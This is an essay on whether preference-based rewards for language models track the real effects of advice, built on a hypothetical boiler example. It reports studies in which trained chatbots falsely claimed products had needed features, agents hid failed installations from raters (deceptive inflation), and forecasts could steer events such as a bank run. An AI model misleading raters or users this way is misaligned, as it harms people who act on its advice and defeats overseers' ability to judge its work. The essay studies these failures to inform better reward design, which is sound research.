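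The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn hold that a speaker can assert only if others can sanction it. Hearers must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to the fact that they do, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn allow that training on human feedback might meet the second condition, because people's assessments of a model's credibility shape how it behaves. They think current chatbots fail the third. They compare them to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to complain, which responds to feedback even though losing credibility isn't bad for it. Williams and Bayne reply that a proto-asserter would be expected to meet only some of the conditions. Tiehen also allows, in a footnote, that there may be room for this category.

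The middle position seems the most plausible, but the boiler example doesn't depend on it. If someone spends £3,000 because of reply A, the money is gone whether the model advised them, proto-advised them or merely produced a sentence that looked like advice. Tiehen grants that a model's sentences keep their conventional meaning, and readers need little more than that to understand and act on them. Even the ants could cause a traveller to go to N'Djamena. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that chatbots aren't proper communicative agents under Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication but still affect people's communicative agency.

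The dispute affects how to describe what happened. Austin defines a perlocutionary act as something a speaker does by speaking, so if there is no speaker, there is strictly no such act, only a text's effect on its reader. Corvi and colleagues deal with this by locating the meaning of a system's output in the reader's uptake, without ascribing any intention to the system. For A to have perlocutionary effects in their sense, which is the one needed here, it is enough that the user reads A as advice.

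Whether a reply counts as a speech act may also affect who should answer for bad advice. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that either chatbots don't speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility that can apply to the chatbot itself. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) suggests that the consequences of a reply may mean something very different to a model than to the people affected. Both points assume that a chatbot's replies have consequences.

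### Whether a rating is already a consequence

Someone who accepts this can still object that reward already scores a consequence of the reply. A rater reads reply A, finds it convincing and picks it over B. The rater's conviction and the resulting choice are both perlocutionary effects by Austin's definition. The choice also comes after the reply and before the update, so it falls within the incentivized episode as Carlsmith defines it. Training on live ratings therefore involves effects on people.

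For some requests, a reply affects the rater in much the way the user wants to be affected. This happens when the effect comes from reading the reply, since the rater reads it just as a user would. If a user wants a joke and the rater laughs, the rating roughly reflects what the user wanted. The same is true if a user wants compound interest explained and the reply makes the rater understand it for the first time.

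The boiler case differs because most of what matters comes from acting on the advice, and the rater doesn't act on it. They have no faulty boiler, won't spend £3,000 and won't be cold in January. They give a verdict on the reply, which is itself an illocutionary act on Austin's list. Similarly, an examiner can be impressed by a medical student's treatment plan without any patient getting better. A reply that wins the rater over by misleading them may harm a user who acts on it.

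The rater is also only one reader. The three people who received reply A had three different outcomes, and a rater's reaction would add a fourth without revealing any of the others. A developer could instead ask the boiler's owner, who is the right person to ask, for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But if the owner responds right after reading, the rating comes before the purchase.

In most training there isn't even a live rater, because a reward model supplies the scores. The two arrangements differ in where the human reaction comes:

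```
Live rating:   reply A → rater's reaction → score → update

Reward model:  raters' reactions to other replies → reward model
               reply A → reward model → score → update
```

In the second arrangement, the reward model computes 0.8 from the text alone. Nobody reads A, so there is no uptake, and nobody is convinced, alarmed or misled. The 0.8 does depend on human reactions, but people had those reactions to other replies before the model wrote A, so A can't have caused them.

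Let $a$ be a rater's reaction to the prompt $x$ and reply $y$. With live rating, the reward is some function of that reaction, $r = h(a)$. With a reward model, it is $r = r_\phi(x,y)$, where the weights $\phi$ were fitted to reactions to earlier replies. Once $\phi$ is fixed, the reward no longer depends on $a$. If every rater came to hate replies like A, a live rating would drop, but the reward model would still return 0.8. That score would change only if the developer collected new judgements and refitted the reward model. If those judgements included some of A, a rater's reaction to A would influence later updates, but not the update produced by A's own score of 0.8.

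A defender of the objection can reply that a reward model predicts how a rater would react, so training still pushes the language model towards replies that have a certain effect on raters. This fairly describes the reward model's purpose, but when the prediction differs from how a rater would actually react, the update follows the prediction.

The score is itself a consequence of the reply, since the computer wouldn't have produced it otherwise, but the same is true of any reward, including one that a program gives for using an even number of letters. An objection based on this fact has nothing to do with readers. It is more interesting as a claim about what raters know, since a rater's good guess about the winter's bills could add information about them to the reward before anyone has paid them.

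## Rating a reply by the effects it is expected to have

A rater can only guess what will happen over the coming winter. Preference training is often described as people looking at what a model did, imagining the results, and favouring the action whose results they would welcome more. On this description, reply A's score of 0.8 already reflects what the rater expects to happen to the boiler and the bills.

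There is a good case for rating a reply by its expected effects. A rater who used to be a heating engineer, for example, has seen what happens to households that keep a 15-year-old boiler for one more winter and to households that replace one too soon. That experience affects which of two replies about a boiler the rater prefers, so the reward reflects the consequences of similar advice without the developer having to wait for anyone's bills.

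A forecast can even be a better training signal than a result. Suppose B works out for seven households in ten. A developer who scored B by following one household would mark it as a failure three times in ten through bad luck alone, while a rater who knows the odds would give it 0.7 every time. (Following several hundred households would also solve this, at much greater cost.)

### The rating as an expected value

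To state the view exactly, let $s$ be one way things could turn out, $u(s)$ how good that would be for the user, and $b(s \mid x,y)$ the probability that the rater gives it after reading the prompt $x$ and the reply $y$. The reward is then the utility that the rater expects:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_s b(s \mid x,y)\,u(s)$$

Let $u$ be 1 if the advice has worked out by spring and 0 if it hasn't. The scores of 0.8 and 0.6 then mean that the rater gives A an 80% chance of working out and B a 60% chance. The developer would presumably prefer to reward the actual expected utility,

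$$V(x,y) = \sum_s P(s \mid x,y)\,u(s)$$

where $P$ stands for the real probabilities among people who receive the reply. The formulas differ only in whose probabilities they use. If the rater's are right, $r$ equals $V$, and plain REINFORCE makes the same update on average as it would if the developer waited until spring.

Raters usually choose between replies instead of stating probabilities, but this makes little difference. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model these choices by putting the rater's expected values into the formula developers use to fit reward models, so the rater tends to choose the option they expect to go better. A reward model fitted to enough of these choices recovers $r$ up to a constant. Lang and colleagues regard this model of human choice as optimistic.

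### Effects that have not happened yet

Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, considers a supervisor who is extremely good at such forecasts. Put into days of the week, the example compares these two procedures:

```
Counting:     Monday: action → Friday: coins arrive → Saturday: update
Forecasting:  Monday: action → Tuesday: forecast of Friday's coins → Wednesday: update
```

If the forecast is perfect, Wednesday's update is identical to Saturday's. Carlsmith describes this as information about the coins effectively "traveling back in time", and concedes that if the incentivized episode runs until Friday when the coins are counted, it plausibly does so when they are forecast too. Even when the forecaster is good but not perfect, the update is in a sense sensitive to coins that don't exist yet.

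Carlsmith still leaves forecasts out of the definition and calls sensitivity through prediction "more philosophically fraught". The distinction also matters in practice. If a thief takes the coins on Thursday, Saturday's update changes, but Wednesday's doesn't unless the forecaster foresaw the theft. A forecaster who is regularly wrong about Fridays will also stay wrong until someone compares the forecasts with the coins, which the training procedure doesn't require.

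Forecasts matter even though the definition leaves them out. Carlsmith notes that they are one way training with short episodes could produce a model that optimises over long periods.

### What raters' instructions ask for

Whether real ratings are forecasts depends partly on what developers ask raters to do. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the guidelines for an NVIDIA project in which more than 6,400 people compared pairs of replies. Raters had to score each reply from 1 to 5 on correctness and completeness, clarity, complexity of language, length, and overall helpfulness, then say which reply they preferred and how strongly.

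Most of these criteria concern the text of the reply. A correct reply is "based on facts, no hallucinations, no mistakes", and raters can use a search engine to check. For reply A, a rater would look up whether parts for the boiler are hard to find, and read the reply to see whether it left out the valve or rambles. Overall helpfulness, which is supposed to drive the preference, leaves more room for raters to predict a reply's effects. But the guidelines give the top mark to a reply "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for", so raters judge it against the request rather than by what happens after the user acts.

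Raters also skip any prompt that asks for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. These are areas where the effects of a reply matter a great deal, so the data contain few judgements of the kind that the forecast view has in mind. (Whether the boiler question would get through might depend on whether a rater sees a £3,000 purchase as a financial matter.)

OpenAI came closer to asking for a forecast in its instructions for InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI told contractors in the final evaluations that a harmless output should not cause damage to property, among other harms, or give bad real-world advice. If two outputs were similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, contractors had to ask "which output is more likely to cause harm to an end user". They could only answer that by thinking about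 what the user would do. However, contractors labelling the training data had put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so harm had less weight in the judgements behind the reward than in the final evaluations.

The reasons raters write down are also mostly about the reply. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset, used a language model to sort raters' written justifications by the factors they mentioned. It reports that 90.1% mentioned factors close to the guideline's attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, while 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user or similar factors. But people don't always know or report what swayed them, and earlier research had found that style and agreement influence judgements substantially.

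A defender of the forecast view could reply that developers ask about accuracy because of its effects, since people who act on false information tend to do badly. That seems right, and it implies that a rater who only checks facts could produce a score that tracks consequences more closely than the score of a rater who tries to predict them. Looking up the price of a valve ties the score to a fact that the reply can't change, while a rater who imagines how the user's winter will go may have to rely on what the reply claims.

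### When the reply changes the forecast

The reply can alter the rater's probabilities in two ways. Reply A may persuade the user to buy a boiler, which changes what happens. It also tells the rater that parts are hard to find, which changes the rater's belief about the boiler but not the boiler itself. Suppose that the claim is false and a local shop sells the valve for £60. With some invented probabilities, the ratings might look like this:

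| Reply | Rater's forecast that it works out | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| A without the claim about parts | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A with the claim | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The false sentence adds 0.3 to A's reward, so A beats B instead of losing to it. The sentence does not help the household, and in practice it would probably do harm, because more users would follow A.

Lang and colleagues study the same difficulty in settings where raters can't see everything an agent has done. In one example, the agent must install two pieces of software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can discard error messages, so when the log shows nothing about the second installation, the rater doesn't know whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. If the rater is trusting enough, training teaches the agent to hide failures.

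The paper's term for this is deceptive inflation, in which the agent makes raters overestimate its results by more than the best policy would, and gets better ratings than that policy. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, because the agent can learn the behaviour by trial and error. Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, illustrates it in an interview with Daniel Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, with a childhood memory of being told to clean the house and sweeping the dirt under the furniture. The paper also describes overjustification, in which the agent gives raters a more accurate impression of its good work but does worse at the task as a result. Emmons's example is a child who detours through the living room with a broom, passing in front of the television so that the parents can see the cleaning is under way.

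Suppose one policy gets the best possible ratings but isn't optimal, while another is optimal but gets lower ratings. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what raters see, the top-rated policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

Their paper also has a result that favours the forecast view. If raters knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly about the world, their ratings would be right on average even if they observed nothing. A rater who knew that the model says parts are scarce for every boiler would ignore that claim. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and it would be hard to maintain even if it held at the start, because training changes the model and raters would have to keep revising how much they trust it. A reward model can't adjust for such changes until the developer refits it.

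Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see. In four small tests, a method that accounted for the raters' limited view found the best policy three times, while ordinary training never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. Sometimes even unlimited ratings aren't enough to determine what a rater wants. In the installation example, a success leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard error messages, so developers can't tell from the ratings how the rater would value each case. In a similar example, the ratings do contain enough information to determine what the rater wants, even though a successful installation and a skipped one can leave the same log.

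### Foresight and hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version July 2026) makes a similar argument about what happens when a user later acts on an agent's advice, whereas Lang and colleagues were concerned with what the agent hides during a task. It proposes showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge the reply.

Let $z$ be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, and let $s$ be the state of the world, such as whether a certain television has 8K resolution. $EU(s,z)$ is the utility to expect if the world is in state $s$ and the user acts on $z$. Liang and colleagues define two values:

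$$\text{foresight value} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big] \qquad \text{hindsight value} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

In both formulas $z$ affects the utility, because a user who thinks the television has 8K resolution is more likely to buy it. In the foresight value, the state of the world also comes from beliefs that the conversation has shaped, whereas in the hindsight value it comes from a simulator, $P_W$, and the developer can leave the conversation out of its input. A false claim about the television can then still lead to a purchase, but it can't change the simulated television's resolution.

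Liang and colleagues also prove that the simulation doesn't have to run forever. If each step into the future counts for less by a factor $\gamma$, stopping after $N$ steps changes the comparison between two replies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this bound is 18 when $N$ is 0, about 2.2 after 20 steps and below 0.1 after 50. Ordinary ratings correspond to $N = 0$. The bound covers only the steps that the simulation leaves out, and assumes that the simulated ones are accurate.

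### Simulated shops, restaurants and courses

The experiments used an online shop, a restaurant guide and a course adviser. The shop sells ten kinds of product. In each conversation, the customer chooses from three products, each with a price and eight features that may be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot sees all the prices and features. The customer needs one particular feature and can learn about it only by asking.

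Llama-3.1-70B played the customers, rated the service and simulated the outcomes. The chatbots were the smaller models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each of the three settings, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons between two conversations for training and 1,000 for validation, and generated another 1,200 scenarios for testing. They trained some chatbots on immediate ratings, which the simulated customer based only on the conversations, and others on hindsight ratings, which the customer gave after learning whether the chosen product met the requirement.

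Utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. In one scenario, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Televisions A (\$1,860) and C (\$1,438) have it, while the resolution of B (\$1,010) is unspecified. Buying C gives a utility of 1, and buying A gives 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings wrote that B had 8K resolution, so the customer bought B. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended C.

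As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell below zero. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction rescaled to the range −1 to 1. PPO is the reinforcement learning method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and DPO trains the model on the recorded choices without a separate reward model.

| Method | Ratings used in training | Satisfaction | Utility |
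|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The 0.97 corresponds to about 4.9 out of 5. Since no purchase can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. If nobody had bought anything, the average would have been 0, so the chatbot trained on immediate ratings was far worse than no shop assistant, and the one trained on hindsight ratings was somewhat better than none. Training Llama-3-8B on immediate ratings also moved satisfaction and utility in opposite directions in the restaurant and course settings, and training on hindsight ratings again improved utility.

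Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, later examined what the models trained on immediate ratings had learned. They varied the chatbot's information about whether the cheapest product in each scenario had the feature the customer wanted. When the list showed that the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before this training and 67.9% afterwards. When the list didn't specify, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

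They also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the products to estimate what the models believed. The models didn't seem to have become much more confused about the facts, but what they told customers depended far less on those facts. True but misleading statements also did more damage after the training, when each was associated with a drop of 0.89 in the customer's utility, compared with 0.49 before. A rater who checks each sentence for accuracy could accept these statements, although NVIDIA's guidelines include a checkbox for missing key information.

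Training on hindsight ratings didn't make the chatbots fully informative either, because a hindsight rating covers only the consequences that the rater sees. In another scenario, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which one model offers for \$950 and another for \$770. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings mentioned only the \$950 model, and the customer bought it. Utility was 770/950, or about 0.81, but the customer would have been satisfied, because the simulated outcome showed that the racks were adjustable but not that a cheaper model had them too.

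### How an inaccurate simulator can still help

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot writes. Training therefore doesn't reward the chatbot for trying to distort them.

Suppose a customer will buy a product if the chatbot claims that it has the right feature, and otherwise will buy nothing. A suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. The real chance that the product has the feature is 10%, but the simulator's estimate is 30%. A rater who scores the reply immediately and is 95% convinced by the claim expects a utility of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so training reinforces the claim. With the simulator, the average outcome of the claim is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is worse than the 0 from no purchase, so training discourages the claim even though the simulator's estimate is three times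 too high.

However, if the simulator put the chance at 60%, the claim would score 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and training would favour it even though it is usually false. Because the simulator is independent of the conversation, the chatbot can't improve its score by changing the forecast, but it can still gain by talking people into purchases that the simulator overrates. The argument holds only if the simulator is independent of the conversation and not so optimistic that it gets the better choice wrong. The rater also still reads the conversation, and might forgive a bad outcome because the chatbot was charming.

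The experiments give some support to the claim that a weaker simulator is enough. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, utility after PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained chatbots. They picked ten shop scenarios and assigned 20 participants to each. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants chose which questions to ask, read answers that the chatbot had generated in advance, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

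| | Immediate ratings in training | Hindsight ratings in training |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally (top row), although one led to much better purchases. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, participants' first ratings did not correlate significantly with the utility they ended up with. A developer with only those first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

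This is good evidence that people can be satisfied with advice that will fail them, but the study tested finished chatbots, and the ratings used in training came from a language model. To check that the model was a fair substitute for people, Liang and colleagues gave ten training scenarios to 30 people each, and the majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten. That is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match all ten about once in 18 tries.

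The tasks were also much simpler than most requests for advice. Each customer had one absolute requirement, a list showed whether a product met it, and nobody spent their own money or lived with the product. The outcome mostly depended on facts that were already true when the reply was given, so a rater who had seen the list could have caught the same false claims in an immediate rating, without hindsight. How the boiler owner's winter turns out depends on the weather, the quality of the repair and what the owner does next, which no list contains. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for situations with many stages.

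### What a forecast-based rating scores

These results don't refute the forecast view, but they do change what it can claim. If ratings are forecasts, one can write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = V(x,y) + \big(r(x,y) - V(x,y)\big)$$

where $V$ is the utility that the reply can really be expected to bring and the bracket is the rater's error. Training pushes up the sum, and it makes no difference to the update which part has grown. For a joke, the rater is in nearly the same position as the user, so the error has little room to grow. For the boiler, improving $V$ takes knowledge of the valve, while raising the error may take just one confident sentence about spare parts.

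How closely a forecast-based reward reflects real consequences therefore depends on the request, the rater and how easily the model can find mistakes that persuade the rater. The reward always scores what the rater believes about the effects after reading the reply, so a reply can score well either because it would help the user or because it misleads the rater into thinking it would.

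## What a reward on consequences would have to measure

A developer who wanted to score what a reply really brings about, not what a rater believes it will, would have to follow the reply into someone's life and bring back a number before training ended. Five conditions would have to hold:

1. The effect occurs. A household reads the advice and acts on it.
2. The developer observes the effect. The household reports what it spent, or shares its bills.
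3. The developer credits the effect to the reply. The household would have spent some of the money anyway, so only the difference from what would have happened without the reply counts.
4. The developer puts a value on the effect. £200 and three cold days have to become one number.
5. The value reaches the update in time.

Consequences are hard to observe because the advice affects which ones can be seen. A household that follows B finds out whether the valve was at fault, while one that follows A scraps the old boiler and may never know. If a £200 repair would have fixed the old boiler, the owner has wasted £2,800 but may still be delighted with the new one.

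### Facts that the reply cannot change

Many rewards depend on facts about the world but not on the reply's effects on it. For example, a program might compare a model's answer that 17 × 24 is 408 with a stored answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) writes such a reward as a function of the model's answer and the known one. The model's answer affects the reward but cannot change the product of 17 and 24.

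To separate the two cases, let $w$ be the fact that the reward checks, and $w(y)$ what that fact would be if the model gave reply $y$:

$$\text{world-dependent: } r = g(y, w) \qquad\qquad \text{effect-dependent: } r = g\big(y, w(y)\big)$$

A reward is effect-dependent if changing the reply, with everything else held fixed, would change the fact the reward is based on. A coding agent's reward is effect-dependent because a different edit leaves different files, though the effect stays in the sandbox.

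Forecasting is a more interesting case because the reward depends on facts about the world that nobody knows when the question is asked. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The model read a question and some earlier news headlines, then gave a probability $p$. Its reward was $-(p-z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The squared error is called the Brier score, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. After further training on 100,000 machine-written questions, combining seven of the model's forecasts gave an average score of 0.190 on later questions. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, scored 0.202, and the market prices scored 0.151.

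*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes its training outcomes as "independent of the model". The training questions were about events that had already happened, with all later news hidden from the model, so its forecasts couldn't have influenced those events. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, training cut the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179.

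*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a model on questions whose answers are not yet known. Each day at 20:00, the software collects questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The model searches the web and gives a probability, which the software stores. At 20:30 the next evening, the software looks up the results, fills in the rewards and updates the model. Three small models generally became more accurate over eight days of training.

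FutureWorld shows that a reward can be delayed until the real outcome is known, at least for a day. Over five days, though, the software couldn't retrieve an average of 35.65% of the answers on schedule, because organisers had postponed the event or the website hadn't published the result. Han and colleagues discarded those questions. All the questions were about public events with a known web page to check. Finding out what happened with boilers would mean asking private households months later, and those who answered might differ from those who didn't.

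So forecast training can satisfy the conditions on observation, value and time, but it fails the first condition because the temperature in Dallas isn't an effect of the forecast. A model can get the maximum reward even if its forecasts affect no one.

Such training could still improve rewards on advice indirectly. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for evidence and forecast the same event on several dates. They split its shortfall into an information gap, caused by evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, caused by misjudging the evidence it had. Training improved both the searching and the judging, and reduced the total Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on questions with two or more possible answers. Spreading the probability evenly across the answers scores 0.771. A judge with these skills might also make better guesses about boilers, but its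 ratings would still be forecasts.

### A forecast that helps to cause the event

Most work on scoring forecasts assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to McCarthy in 1956. Under this assumption, a forecaster graded by the Brier score does best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

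A published forecast can break the assumption. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the paper prints probability $p$, the chance of a run becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

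A forecast is accurate if $f(p) = p$, which holds at 10%, 60% and 90%. With the Brier reward used above, the formula gives these results:

| Printed chance of a run | Chance once readers have seen it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 |

The forecast that a bank run is certain gets the highest reward. It isn't quite accurate, and it nearly guarantees the run. Among the accurate forecasts, the one that leaves the bank fairly safe gets exactly the same reward as the one that probably ruins it.

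This reward is effect-dependent, since a different forecast would have changed what depositors did. The effect occurs, the developer can observe it, and it can influence the training update. But the reward is given for a match between the forecast and the event, whether or not the bank survives. A reward can therefore depend on a text's consequences without being higher when those consequences are better.

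Whether training would teach a model to exploit this depends on how the developer runs it. If the model trains only on past events, no forecast can gain by changing one. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that some procedures lead to accurate forecasts even when forecasts do have influence. These procedures treat the chance of the event as fixed while adjusting the forecast to match it, then repeat with the new chance. (Choosing a different scoring rule can bring the best-paid forecast as close to accuracy as one likes for yes-or-no questions, but not for questions with three or more answers.)

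*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) raises the possibility that a model trained entirely on historical data could still start choosing forecasts for their influence once people use it and it knows they will react. This behaviour would come from how the model generalises, since its reward didn't score influence. Turtel and colleagues didn't test feedback from forecasts in use.

### The cost of each reply

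In the boiler example, an effect-dependent reward could start from what the household spends. Suppose replacing the boiler costs £3,000, checking and fixing the valve costs £200, and the valve is at fault in 70% of cases. If the valve isn't at fault, a household that follows B pays the £200 and then has to replace the boiler anyway.

| | Valve at fault (70%) | Boiler failing (30%) | Expected cost |
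|---|---|---|---|
| Follows A | £3,000 | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Follows B | £200 | £3,200 | £1,100 |

The £1,100 is £200 + 0.3 × £3,000. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an act's consequences are what happens if someone does it rather than the alternatives, so measuring the effect of the advice means comparing these costs with what households would have spent without it. If half would have replaced the boiler and half would have checked the valve first, the average cost without advice is £2,050. On average, reply A therefore costs a household £950 more than no advice, and reply B costs £950 less.

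The £950 effect is an average that hardly any household experiences. Half of those who receive A would have bought a boiler anyway, so A changes nothing for them. For the other half, it raises the expected cost by £1,900. A household's bills don't show which half it belongs to, so a developer would have to estimate the effect by comparing many households that got the advice with similar ones that didn't, ideally with the advice assigned at random.

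Comparing each reply with no advice shows whether the advice is better than none. Training doesn't need this comparison to prefer B, which is still £1,900 cheaper than A after £2,050 is subtracted from both costs. But if a model could only write A, users would be better off if it gave no advice, and a reward that only ranks the model's replies against one another can't show this.

### Credit for what follows

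Ordinary policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE give an action credit for any rewards that come after it. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as reasoning *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after it, therefore because of it". Their example is a girl who plays football badly with strangers and wins because one teammate turns out to be excellent. These methods would reinforce everything she did in the match. They are right on average, because the errors cancel out over matches with random teammates, but they need a lot of matches.

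Their remedy is to adjust the baseline using facts learned later, if the action didn't influence them. The teammate's skill qualifies, and so does the state of the valve, which the advice can't have changed. Once an engineer has inspected the valve, the developer can compare B with what A would have cost in the same house. B saved £2,800 if the valve was at fault and lost £200 if it wasn't, which again averages £1,900. The household's satisfaction wouldn't qualify, because the reply may have affected it.

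Credit also depends on which alternative the developer compares an action with. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, define an action's credit as its causal effect compared with a baseline policy, which might act at random, follow a fixed reference or do what the model usually does. Suppose the model already gives reply A nine times in ten. Its usual advice then costs £2,810 on average, and A is only £190 worse than that, but £950 worse than no advice. Both differences are correct, but a developer who reported £190 as the harm done by A would badly mislead people.

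Training can favour the more expensive reply even when the reward measures costs correctly. As described earlier, some training runs divide by the spread of the rewards in a group. With one A and one B tried on identical houses, this gives the cheaper reply +1 and the other −1, so a saving of £2,800 counts the same as a loss of £200. That does no harm if the valve is at fault 70% of the time. But if it were at fault only 40% of the time, training would favour A because A would win 60% of the comparisons, even though B would cost £2,000 on average and A £3,000.

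When Turtel and Franklin's team trained a forecasting model with division by the spread of rewards, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. An overconfident forecast often gains a little reward and occasionally loses a lot, and the division hides how much larger the losses are. Ye and colleagues proved that this division can shift the probabilities a model learns to report, though not always towards overconfidence.

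### When good advice turns out badly

In the unlucky 30% of cases, B costs £3,200, which is £200 more than A, so a reward based on one such household would penalize the better reply.

Consequentialists in ethics disagree about cases like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The teenager dies in a freak accident on the way. If actual consequences determine what is right, Alice acted wrongly. Some utilitarians accept this but say she isn't to blame, because she couldn't have foreseen the accident. Others hold that rightness depends on the consequences that were likely, or that a person could reasonably have foreseen, so buying the ticket was right. On this second view, B was the right advice even in the unlucky 30%, where the first view would call it wrong.

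Over many households, the average cost of following B approaches the expected £1,100, so a reward on actual results can teach the reply that is best in expectation. Tomasik (2013), in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?*, makes the same point about praise and blame. Mariko, a girl in a fishing family, kills each fish quickly to spare it a slow death, but in 1% of cases she misses and may make things worse. If success counts +1, failure −1 and leaving the fish to suffocate 0, a simple learning algorithm will value her method at about 0.98 and keep using it, without anyone having to work out the expected value.

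In the boiler example, luck averages out quickly. If three households follow B, their average cost exceeds £3,000 only if all three are unlucky, which happens 2.7% of the time. With ten households, the chance that the average exceeds £3,000 is less than one in 100,000.

Rewards based on measured outcomes can miss rare disasters. Suppose that keeping the old boiler also carries a one-in-10,000 chance of carbon monoxide poisoning. A developer who followed 1,000 households would see no poisoning about 90% of the time, and the rewards would not reflect the risk. If one case did occur, it would make the risk look ten times larger than it is. Tomasik recommends judging by expected value when trials are few or failure would be disastrous, and the same advice seems right here. For this kind of harm, a reward based on a forecast may be better than one based on measurement, because a heating engineer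 who knows about carbon monoxide can mark B down for leaving out the risk before anyone gets hurt.

### Whose costs, and for how long

The calculation so far covers one household's spending over one winter. Changing the period can reverse the result. Suppose a repaired boiler lasts three more years and a new one lasts 15, so each year of the new boiler's life is worth £200. The probabilities and prices stay the same.

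| What the developer counts | A | B | Cheaper reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in the first winter | £3,000 | £1,100 | B, by £1,900 |
| Spending over three years, including the replacement at the end | £3,000 | £3,200 | A, by £200 |
| The same, minus the value of the life left in the boiler | £600 | £380 | B, by £220 |

The advice and the boiler are the same in every row. The second row makes A look better only because the developer stops counting just after B's households have paid for boilers they have yet to use. The third row is probably the fairest, but it again relies partly on a forecast, because it includes an estimate of how long a boiler will last.

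The choice of whose outcomes to count matters as much. The £3,000 is a cost to the household and income to an installer. In a rented house, the landlord pays for the boiler and the tenant is cold without it, so the same reply could be good for one and bad for the other. A reward based on the user's spending leaves out the effects on everyone else.

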